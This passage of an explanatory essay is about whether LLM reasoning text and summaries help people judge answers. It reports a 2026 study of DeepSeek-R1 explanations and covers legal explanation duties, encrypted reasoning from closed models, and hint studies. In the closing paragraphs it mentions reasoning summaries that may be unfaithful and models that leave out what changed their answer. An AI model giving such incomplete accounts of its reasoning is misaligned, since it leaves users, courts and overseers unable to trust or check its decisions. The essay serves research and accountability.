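Users mostly want to know whether to believe an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation. The figures for wrong answers are derived from the researchers' other results.

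| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of that text | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people without informing them. Their figures are slightly more favorable, because readers of the full text accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. But the text did not help them catch mistakes. Only the arguments on both sides seem to have helped with that, and with groups this small, a difference of six points could be chance.

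A court must judge whether a company has explained the procedure and principles it "actually applied", as the CJEU's ruling in CK's case requires. If the lender sent the applicant its model's reasoning text, a mention of district P would be good evidence that her address played a part, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that it did not. The better test is still to submit her application with different addresses, and to do so many times because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

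The full text would still be worth having, because it existed before the dispute began and nobody wrote it to persuade the applicant. It resembles the minutes of a meeting, while a summary is closer to a press release. But a lender that rents a closed model doesn't have a readable copy. Anthropic, for instance, sends customers the full reasoning only in encrypted form, which its servers can decode but the customers cannot. The lender would owe the applicant an explanation based on a record it could not read, and a court would have to ask the developer for the readable text.

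Outside researchers face the same obstacle. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used OpenAI models to assess 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It evaluated only their final assessments because the full reasoning was unavailable and the summaries were often empty and possibly unfaithful. The large hint studies of 2026 by Young and by Gema and colleagues covered only open-weight models. Without the full reasoning, outsiders cannot measure how often the leading closed models leave out what changed their answer.
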